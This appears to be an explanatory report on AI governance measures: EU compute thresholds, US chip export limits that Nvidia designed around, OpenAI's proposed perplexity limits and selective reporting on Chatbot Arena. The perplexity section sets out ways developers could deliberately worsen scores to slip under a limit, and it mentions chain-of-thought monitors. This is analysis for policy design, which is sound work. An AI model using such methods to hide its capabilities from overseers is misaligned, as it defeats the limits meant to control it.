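When Kumar and Manning ran the method on 2020 to 2023, all the true counts fell within its 90 per cent intervals. This test is weaker evidence than it seems, because the proportions came from an overlapping period. The database also includes only notable models, so the medians are probably too low. But not every model above the threshold has to comply with the law. Some are available only in China, for example, and others came out before the EU duties began.

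The forecast suggests that raising the EU threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would delay growth in the number of covered models by about two years. The median forecast is 47 models above 10^26 FLOP at the end of 2027, almost the same as the 45 forecast above 10^25 at the end of 2025. The number would continue to climb after that. If the Commission aims to watch 10 to 20 models, as Erben and colleagues recommend, it would have to raise a fixed threshold often.

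Kumar and Manning therefore also examine thresholds that move with the largest training run. In one version, a regulator identifies the largest existing model and, for the next three months, applies the rules to any new model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. They expect such a rule to cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028, with 90 per cent intervals ranging from 6 to 35 over the period. The regulator's workload would stay roughly constant, and developers would know the threshold before releasing a model because it is set in advance.

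A moving threshold depends on an accurate figure for the largest training run, which its developer may not publish. A developer planning a run longer than three months also may not know at the start which threshold will apply at release. And the threshold responds only to what the largest developer does. If the largest run is 5 × 10^26, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and a new model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens falls below it, although the same model would have been covered when the largest run was 10^26. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between fixed and moving thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from a model's position relative to the frontier. A moving threshold suits a regulator who worries mostly about new and untested capabilities, but not one who worries about what a criminal could do with last year's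 best model, which becomes cheaper to reproduce each year while the threshold rises.

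## Chip performance limits in US export controls

US export controls apply to the speed of a single chip, unlike the training-compute thresholds in AI law. A company needs a licence to sell a chip above the limit to China, because the US government wants to keep China from using advanced AI for military purposes. Speed stands in for the chip's usefulness in building such AI. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, has twice redesigned its products for China so that they fell just below the limit. It did so lawfully and openly, so nobody has to infer its motive from a statistical pattern.

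### The two conditions of 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security set the first limit in October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. The bureau required a licence only for chips that met both of two conditions. The chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, had to be at least 4,800. The chip also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, not counting traffic between the chip and its memory. For most applications, the bureau would refuse the licence by default.

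Multiplying trillions of operations per second by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale, since a chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A chip reaches the 4,800 threshold with 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives 4,992, just over the threshold. Its links run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the threshold for transfer speed.

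Nvidia could sell a chip in China without a licence as long as the chip didn't meet both conditions. It kept the A100's processing speed, cut the speed of its links to 400 gigabytes per second, and sold this version as the A800. In 2023 it did the same with its newer H100, whose links run at 900 gigabytes per second, and called the Chinese version the H800. The H800 had more than three times the rule's processing threshold and still needed no licence. Nvidia had to make the cuts in link speed permanent because the rule also covered chips that a user could reprogram to reach 600 gigabytes per second.

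Slower links make a chip worse for training because a large training run uses thousands of chips that must constantly exchange results, and a chip does no useful work while it waits for data. Engineers can reduce the waiting by arranging the work so that chips exchange less data or keep calculating during transfers. Software can't make up for missing processing speed in the same way, so when Nvidia slowed the links, it cut the capability its customers could most easily do without.

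### Total processing performance and performance density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) acknowledged that some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The revision dropped the condition on links, as the law firm Baker McKenzie noted, and used two measures:

total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × bit length

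performance density = TPP / chip area in square millimetres

Only the area of logic made with modern, non-planar transistors counts. The bureau takes the highest speed that the manufacturer claims, but for "dense" arithmetic. This matters for the H100, because its data sheet advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second in a mode that skips half the multiplications when enough of the numbers are zero. Without that mode the figure is 1,979 trillion, so

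H100: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The chip that Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 revision, the H20, has a reported speed of 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a later TechCrunch estimate that 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s. That is about 16,000 TPP per chip, which agrees with the first result.

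The table uses Nvidia's figures for its server versions, and reported ones for the H20.

| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips (GB per second) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | Covered in 2022 | Covered in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3.35 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3.35 | No | Yes |
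| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | No | No |

The H20's links are as fast as the H100's and more than twice as fast as the H800's. Nvidia had no reason to limit link speed after the bureau stopped counting it.

The performance density limit addresses a different workaround, buying many small chips instead of one large one. If a designer splits an 800-square-millimetre chip with a TPP of 8,000 into four, each quarter has a TPP of only 2,000 but still has a density of 10. The 2023 rule covers all four because it controls any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Below a TPP of 1,600, density no longer matters, and about ten chips just under that threshold would match the TPP of one H100. Linking ten chips to do the work of one is expensive, which is presumably why the bureau accepted the gap.

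The revision also created a middle band of data-centre chips that a seller could ship to China after notifying the bureau and waiting 25 days for an objection. The band covered chips with a density below 5.92 that had either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. If the H20 has the same area as the H100, 814 square millimetres, its density is 2.9, which puts it outside both parts of the band. Its TPP was 1.3 per cent below 2,400. Nvidia designed the H20 to this lower limit, although most accounts compare the chip with 4,800. A middle band can soften the jump in duties that produces bunching, but chips can still bunch just below its lower edge.

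### What the H20 could still do

The H20 has 15 per cent of the H100's processing performance, but it reads its memory about a fifth faster. Memory speed matters more for one common use, generating text with a language model, because the model produces one token at a time and the chip has to read all the parameters in use from memory for each token.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each, or 70 gigabytes. The memory bandwidth sets a ceiling on how fast one chip can write a single answer:

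H20: 4,000 / 70 = 57 tokens per second

H100: 3,350 / 70 = 48 tokens per second

Generating each token takes about 2 operations per parameter, or 140 billion for a model with 70 billion parameters. At 57 tokens per second, the H20 performs 8 trillion operations per second, less than 3 per cent of its maximum, so the processing power that Nvidia removed would have been idle. The H20 also has 96 gigabytes of memory against the H100's 80, which leaves more room for the model's running record of each conversation.

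The H20's advantage shrinks when a company serves many users at once, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for every conversation in the batch. In this example, the H20 runs out of processing power at about 37 simultaneous answers, while the H100 could in theory handle nearly 300 if its memory had room for them. The H100 is also much faster at processing a long prompt, because it can process all the words together. The H20 was therefore well suited to fast individual answers and long conversations, but poorly suited to serving many users cheaply.

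The bureau had aimed the 2023 rule mainly at training, so leaving out memory was partly a choice. Nvidia designed the H20 around the rule's metric but kept its strong memory performance. Reasoning models then made that performance more valuable and the omission a bigger weakness in the rule. Training these models with reinforcement learning requires them to write enormous numbers of trial answers, which the H20 handles well, and they also write much more per question once they are in use.

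In December 2024 the bureau added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs reported in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The controls made it harder for Chinese firms to build their own AI chips, but the H20, which came with its memory attached, remained on sale.

### From limits to licences

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. In July the government promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

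In a larger reversal, President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so its TPP is also 15,832, more than three times the 2023 limit and nearly seven times the H20's figure. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, which the government also wanted to allow, has a TPP of about 20,900. The government seems to have set the new limit to suit particular chips, whereas in 2022 and 2023 Nvidia had designed chips to meet the limit.

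The policy also added a quota that limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the quantity that American customers receive for domestic use, according to the Federal Register notice. The quota protects American buyers from shortages, but it is a poor measure of security risk because the permitted number rises with Nvidia's American sales and is unrelated to how many chips a dangerous project would need.

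Approval counts were also a poor measure of deliveries. By May 2026 the bureau had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, but the records list them as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* (Eastland and Ford) reports that Tencent alone had permission for 150,000, although the Pentagon had put it on a list of companies linked to China's military in January 2025. Beijing, which wants its companies to buy Chinese processors, restricted imports. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

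On 17 November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter. It gave no reason. The US government never approved sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### Whether the limits failed

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that the limits failed. They point out that Chinese companies trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, on chips that complied with the rules. They also argue that many military uses need little compute. Ukraine's forces, for example, run models with only millions of parameters on hardware about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200. In their view, the US government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so commercial interests could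 renegotiate the limits whenever priorities changed.

DeepSeek-R1 is stronger evidence against the 2022 rule than against the 2023 rule. DeepSeek reported training R1's base model on 2,048 H800s, a chip the bureau had begun controlling more than a year before R1 appeared. The small military models and the phishing and disinformation models that Puri studied need too little computing power for any practical limit to cover them. Gupta and Reddie's political argument has held up best, because the government approved the H200 without finding that the chip was less dangerous than it had believed.

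On the other reading, the limits worked because a compliant chip was always worse at something, and Chinese companies could not get enough good ones. Matching the arithmetic throughput of 10,000 H100s takes about 67,000 H20s, plus the electricity, networking and buildings to support them. Complying with the 2023 rule meaningfully reduced training capacity, whereas skilled engineers could manage the H800's slower links.

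DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, gave the best-known account of the chip shortage in remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026. He said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could offer 16,000, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*. Huawei expected to make 750,000 that year for all its customers. Liang called the problem "currently basically unsolvable" and expected it to last at least three years.

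These remarks are second-hand, and Liang had a reason to blame supply when explaining to investors why his company trails its rivals. They are also better evidence about Huawei's factories, which US controls on chipmaking equipment affect, than about the limits on Nvidia's products. By late 2026, Beijing's import restrictions were also adding to the shortage. Still, Liang would have had little need for 200,000 Huawei chips if he could have bought H100s freely, and the performance limits are a large part of why he couldn't.

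Allegations of smuggling support the same conclusion. Transformer reports that Michael Kratsios, a senior White House official, claimed the Chinese company Moonshot used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for its Kimi K3 model, either smuggled into China or rented in Thailand. If he is right, the controls failed to keep Moonshot from using the chips, but the company would have had little reason to take the risk if it had enough suitable legal chips.

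The evidence suggests that the 2022 limit did little to slow training while the A800 and H800 were on sale. The 2023 limit made legal chips much worse for training but left them good at running models, and it probably slowed Chinese developers. Nobody can say by how much, because there is no record of what they would have built with unlimited H100s.

### Revising a limit after designers have met it

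If a rule applies only when a chip exceeds two limits, a designer can avoid it by staying under just one, and will choose the one that affects customers least. The 2023 rule removed that choice by making a TPP of 4,800 enough by itself to trigger controls. The January 2026 policy also joins two limits with "and", but it doesn't create the same loophole because a chip must stay below both to qualify for more lenient review.

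In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts. But the bureau took a year to replace the first metric, and buyers could stock up on A800s and H800s in the meantime. The bureau had consulted its technical advisory committees before the first rule, and it consulted them extensively before the second. Their advice is useful but hard to trust, because the companies that know which feature of a chip is cheapest to remove will also design their chips to just meet the limit.

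Another change concerned who supplies the figures. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added checks for the companies that manufacture and package chips. These companies must now presume that certain advanced chips fall under the strictest controls unless they can show otherwise. A November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An unreliable declaration is less useful to a buyer when the chip is presumed to be controlled.

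Case-by-case licensing is harder to design around than a published number, because the government can respond to features the number leaves out. But it is also easier to influence through lobbying. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, campaigned for months for the H200 decision. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of the bureau pressed staff to speed up approvals.

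The November 2026 rule also moved the limit from the performance of a single chip to total performance. Chinese companies could already rent chips in other countries, and the bureau had earlier advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to its rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send covered chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give a Chinese-owned company access to more than 12 million TPP, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of H100s at that limit would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations.

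Because the rule counts total TPP, dividing a large chip into small controlled ones gains nothing. But a limit of 12 million TPP allows the same number of H200s as H100s, about 758, even though the H200 reads its memory 43 per cent faster. The rule combines the totals of data centres that share computing resources or workloads, so a customer still has some room to rent from several unconnected operators. Splitting the work this way would be awkward for training a model but easy for running one, because each copy can answer its own users. The bureau can still require a licence in such a case by notifying a company that its shipment poses an unacceptable risk.

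## OpenAI's proposal to limit models by perplexity

Compute thresholds and chip limits measure what goes into making a model. In an essay of 22 November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed measuring the model itself by its perplexity, which is how well it predicts text it has not seen before. He wants developers to compare their models' perplexity and agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor what AI systems do. His example of a sufficient advance is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

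### Calculating log-perplexity

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To score it on a piece of text, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, an engineer looks up the probability it gave to each token that did come next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages the results:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

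Suppose the text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1:

(0.693 + 0.223 + 2.303) / 3 = 1.073

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, which gives 2.9 here. The model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens at each step. Lower scores are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0. Most of the total here comes from the third token, to which the model gave a low probability. If it had given that token a probability of 0.2, its log-perplexity would have been 0.842.

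Developers have to hold the text out of the training data, because a model could otherwise score well from memory.

Pachocki describes a language model as a compressor, which is mathematically equivalent to a predictor. A program can store a text in less space by giving shorter codes to tokens it predicts with higher probability. A token with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of one eighth takes 3 bits. He argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from training such a compressor on a huge amount of data, and that other methods mainly make use of that intelligence.

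### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI had kept its measurements private until Pachocki published them. They come from a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists the OpenAI scores below and the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The third column converts each score into the geometric mean probability that the model gave to the correct token.

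| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Associated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% | None given |
| A later OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | Resolving open mathematics problems |
| Pachocki's forecast | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51% | New abilities, as yet unknown |

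OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year. Pachocki says that groundbreaking results began after an upgrade to the model at 0.76, and answers to long-standing questions appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks AI research could change as suddenly, perhaps in 2027, with a rapid series of improvements to pre-training that outpaces work on monitoring.

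His account is good evidence that better predictors have been more capable, but weaker evidence that a particular score brings a particular ability. He concedes that it would have been hard to predict which abilities would appear at which score. The 0.68 to 0.70 window is extrapolated from a handful of one company's models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) points out that this window is also not the limit he proposes. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts the story about mathematics but asks how much of the link between score and ability is causal, since almost everything about the models was improving at the same time.

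The scale is also hard to interpret because nobody knows the lowest possible score. Some of what programmers write is unpredictable, so no model could reach 0. If the lowest possible score on OpenAI's code were 0.5, the improvement from 0.99 to 0.91 would have removed 16 per cent of the avoidable error. An equal improvement from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove 31 per cent. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the minimum, according to Mint's *Explained*. A series of limits set at equal intervals would therefore allow larger and larger jumps.

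### What perplexity adds to a compute count

Perplexity's main advantage over compute is that it reflects gains in efficiency. If a developer finds an algorithm that trains an equally good base model (the model after pre-training) with a third of the compute, log-perplexity stays the same. If the developer instead uses the better algorithm with the original amount of compute, log-perplexity improves even though the compute count is unchanged.

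This matters more if AI systems start to find such algorithms themselves. Pachocki argues that perplexity would remain a useful benchmark however much of the research is automated. Thezvi quotes an employee of METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, who was speaking in a personal capacity. He doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for slowing development, but thought it much better than compute alone because efficiency is a large part of the acceleration in AI research.

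Developers can know how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but they can't know the model's exact perplexity. They can forecast it from smaller runs and check it during training, so they could stop at an agreed limit. A regulator would need access to the run to confirm that they had stopped there.

### Gains that leave the score unchanged

Perplexity, like a compute count, does not measure what a finished model gains from tools and longer reasoning. It also leaves out gains from reinforcement learning, because it describes only the base model. Pachocki lists the failure to count gains from outside pre-training among its weaknesses.

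thezvi notes that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, which the measure leaves out. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a clearly better score. A limit set a little below GPT-4's score would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable GPT-5.2. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3, which may be why the measure looks more useful now than it would have a year earlier.

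In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure the gains that perplexity leaves out. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured how well their base models predicted text. He then fitted a linear formula that uses each reasoning model's release date and its base model's log-perplexity to predict its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The formula accounts for 90 per cent of the variation in scores.

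Of two models with the same log-perplexity, the one released a year later scores 6.9 points higher on average. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52 per cent as fast, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the result carries over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if a cap left post-training and longer reasoning as the only ways to improve. He adds that halving the speed of progress might still be worthwhile, or even the right amount to slow it.

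Nineteen models is a small sample, and their developers were free to improve their base models at the same time. Under a cap, developers would probably put more money into post-training, so progress at fixed perplexity could be faster than Ivanov measured. Progress could also slow down if an unchanged base model has no more ability for reinforcement learning to draw out. We can't tell from his estimate which effect would be larger.

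Log-perplexity can also rank two models wrongly on prediction itself, because it rewards confidence as well as accuracy. For example, two models might predict the same ten tokens. The first ranks the correct token highest nine times, with a probability of 0.6 each time, and gives it a probability of 0.3 once. The second ranks the correct token highest only eight times, but with a probability of 0.9 each time, and gives it a probability of 0.3 twice.

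First model: (9 × 0.511 + 1.204) / 10 = 0.58

Second model: (8 × 0.105 + 2 × 1.204) / 10 = 0.33

The second model has a much better log-perplexity, but the token it ranks highest is wrong twice as often. A lower log-perplexity therefore does not guarantee a more accurate model, even on the text used for the test.

### Comparing one laboratory with another

Developers use different tokenisers, the software that splits text into tokens, and smaller tokens are easier to predict. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. For that reason alone, Anthropic's models would have lower perplexity per token and would look closer to any shared limit than they are.

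If one tokeniser produces just 3 per cent more tokens than another from the same text, a model that compresses the text equally well scores 0.68 instead of 0.70. That difference of 0.02 is the full width of Pachocki's window. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart has the same problem, because the company changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Bits per byte removes this distortion by dividing the model's total error by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for everyone:

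bits per byte = log-perplexity × number of tokens / (number of bytes × ln 2)

For example, one tokeniser might split a 12,000-byte file into 3,000 tokens, and the model that uses it might have a log-perplexity of 0.80. Another might split the same file into 4,000 tokens, and its model might score 0.60. Both models come to 0.29 bits per byte, so they predict the file equally well, even though the second model's log-perplexity makes it look far better.

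Bits per byte does not correct for the choice of text. A model trained mostly on code will predict code better than a more capable model trained mostly on prose. The philosopher Toby Ord raised this problem with OpenAI's chart, because recent models have been trained with more emphasis on code. Pachocki concedes that performance on code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.

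Ivanov found that the problem was small among open models. He tested them on nine collections of text newer than any model's training data, grouped into web pages, code, and a mixture. Scores on the three groups correlated strongly, and his main result hardly changed whichever group he used. Scores on single collections agreed less reliably, which is a reason to be careful with a measure based on one company's codebase.

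### Perplexity as a limit

No laboratory has worked under a perplexity limit, so predictions of how one would behave are based on its incentives. Most importantly, developers would start to benefit from a bad score. Companies that want to look advanced have a reason to lower their models' log-perplexity, and the simplest way to cheat is to train on the test text. If a company were close to a limit, it would want to raise its model's log-perplexity instead, which is much easier than lowering it.

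A developer could, for example, multiply every probability its model produces by 0.95 and spread the remaining 5 per cent evenly over all possible tokens. Log-perplexity would rise by about 0.05, from 0.68 to 0.73. The model's ranking of the tokens would not change, so a model that always outputs the top-ranked token would produce the same text. Ivanov gives a more extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z. It has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, but could be arbitrarily capable.

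An auditor with access to the model could undo a crude adjustment like the first one. Subtler methods would be harder to catch. For example, a developer could exclude the kind of code that appears in the test from its training data, and defend this as an ordinary choice about data. The auditor could then train the model briefly on similar text and test it again. If the score improved sharply, the original result understated what the model could do.

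Developers would also have a reason to move effort from pre-training into post-training, even if they never manipulated the score. The boundary between the two stages is partly a matter of labelling, so a developer might stop at 0.71, report that as its base model, and then continue training on ordinary text under another name. A rule would have to specify which version of the model to measure and count any later training of the same kind.

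Companies would also argue about the test, since each would prefer text that its own models predict badly. OpenAI's snapshot is private, so rivals cannot normally check the results, but publishing it would let them filter similar text out of their training data. An independent body could hold several secret collections and replace them regularly, though this would make scores harder to compare over time.

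In the LessWrong comments on Davidmanheim's post, he and Zach Stein-Perlman disagreed about how serious the gaming problem is. Stein-Perlman wrote that a developer could surely worsen a model's perplexity while barely harming the abilities the developer cares about. Davidmanheim replied that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be trivial, but that perplexity is still harder to game than most plausible alternatives. Both agreed that a limit on pre-training alone is not enough. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute or mandatory delays before deployment, because a limit on finished models lets companies keep accumulating better algorithms, which could be stolen or used as soon as the limit ended.

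### Replies and the state of agreement

Supporters answer that Pachocki never proposed perplexity as the only test. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied to the complaint about tokenisers that the company had not made a specific proposal and that an adjustment would not be hard. They are right that the arithmetic is not hard. Davidmanheim accepts that the wording allows for an adjustment, but objects that a good-faith proposal would not leave rivals to explain why the rule needs changing to be fair.

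Using several measurements could also cover post-training, if some of them test the finished model. Much would depend on how the rule combined them, which Pachocki's proposal leaves open. If development stopped only when a model crossed both the perplexity limit and a limit on a capability test, a developer could escape the rule by disguising perplexity alone, as Nvidia escaped the American chip rule of 2022 by cutting only link speed. If crossing either limit were enough, the developer would still have to get past the capability test.

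Other supporters value the disclosure more than any specific limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to track and to build limits around, and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. thezvi argues that the figures would be useful even if they couldn't be compared across companies, because the trend within one company's models shows whether progress is speeding up. Using the figures this way also avoids most of the gaming problem, since developers have little reason to worsen a score that isn't tied to a limit.

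*Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft was the first laboratory to respond. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, reported a score of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base and placed it in the same range as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft used the same tokeniser and, with permission, OpenAI's test set. Suleyman called that access a special case and said that wider comparisons would need other test sets and perhaps bits per byte. He committed Microsoft to sharing its progress on a common test, but not to staying within a limit.

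OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed common limits and called the essay "the most important thing OpenAI has published in awhile". But The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign in the essay, or in TechCrunch's report on it, that any other developer had agreed to the proposal. The essay also doesn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

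Anthropic had published no comparable figures when thezvi wrote. He suggests securities law may be part of the reason, because the company had recently sold shares to the public and was in a quiet period until 14 December. Investors could also ask why its share prospectus had left out such a figure.

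## Benchmark scores on Chatbot Arena and SWE-bench

Perplexity measures how well a base model predicts text. To find out what the finished model can do, people usually look at benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmark scores also inform safety decisions, such as OpenAI's decisions under its Preparedness Framework about what safeguards a new model needs. Two of the best-known benchmarks are Chatbot Arena, where the public votes on which of two answers is better, and SWE-bench, which runs software tests on code that a model has written.

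### How votes become a rating

Chatbot Arena is a website that opened in 2023 and later changed its name to LMArena and then to Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Ranking models by their percentage of wins would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that also ranks players in sports and online games. It gives each AI model i a positive strength πᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

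P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Arena's software finds the model strengths that make the recorded votes most likely and converts them to points, with 400 points for each tenfold difference in strength. Suppose model A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C. Each winner is 64/36 = 1.78 times as strong as the loser, which is a gap of 100 points. A is therefore 200 points above C, and the formula predicts that A would win 76 per cent of votes against C, even if voters have never compared the two directly.

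This works only if the recorded votes are a fair sample, the matches connect all the models, and voters ask for roughly the same things throughout. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined whether Arena met these conditions, using 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show visitors one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

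One problem Singh and colleagues found is that the mix of prompts on Chatbot Arena changes over time. Prompts in Russian rose from 1 per cent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024, and the share of mathematics and coding prompts also grew. A model that Arena has withdrawn keeps a rating based on the older mix. They also found that Arena had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation of four models and two types of task, withdrawing one model halfway through changed the final ranking.

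### Picking the best of many variants

The more serious charge was that Arena let some companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected votes from the site and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate because models' answers about their makers aren't fully reliable, and they may not be typical because the period included Meta's preparations for a big release.

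Private testing can raise a score even if all the variants are equally good, because each rating contains random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution and n variants have the same true rating, then

expected score of the best = true rating + m(n) × standard error

Here m(n) is the average highest value among n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0.56 for 2 draws, 1.54 for 10, and 2.0 for 27. With a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants will therefore score about 20 points too high on average, which is an example of regressional failure.

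A standard error of 10 points is realistic for a new model. If its opponents are equally strong and there are no ties, the standard error is about 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes, which is 10 points at 1,200 votes. Arena publishes ratings after as few as 1,000 votes. Each additional variant a company tests adds less than the one before, and 50 variants would add 22 points in total. Collecting four times as many votes on each variant would halve that gain.

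Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model to the live Chatbot Arena site twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between the two scores. They also submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores for the identical model have overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can choose which score to publish can exploit that noise.

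LMArena's objection to the paper's simulations is stronger. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the benefit of private testing, about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. As LMArena points out, the result depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives 14 points for the same number of tests and votes, so LMArena's figure is plausible.

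LMArena adds that the gain disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. If a variant's 1,200 test votes put it 20 points too high and Arena pools them with 2,000 fresh votes, the expected error falls to 7.5 points. Reducing it to 2 points would take 10,800 fresh votes. The inflation is temporary but largest at launch, when a company most wants a high rank.

Variants also differ in quality, so private testing finds some that voters really do prefer. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, equal to the standard error of each measurement. The highest-scoring variant will on average score 28 points above the mean, and half of that gap will come from a higher true rating. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. But a company that submits only one variant doesn't get this help, and the improvement is only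 in how much Arena's visitors like the model.

### Llama 4

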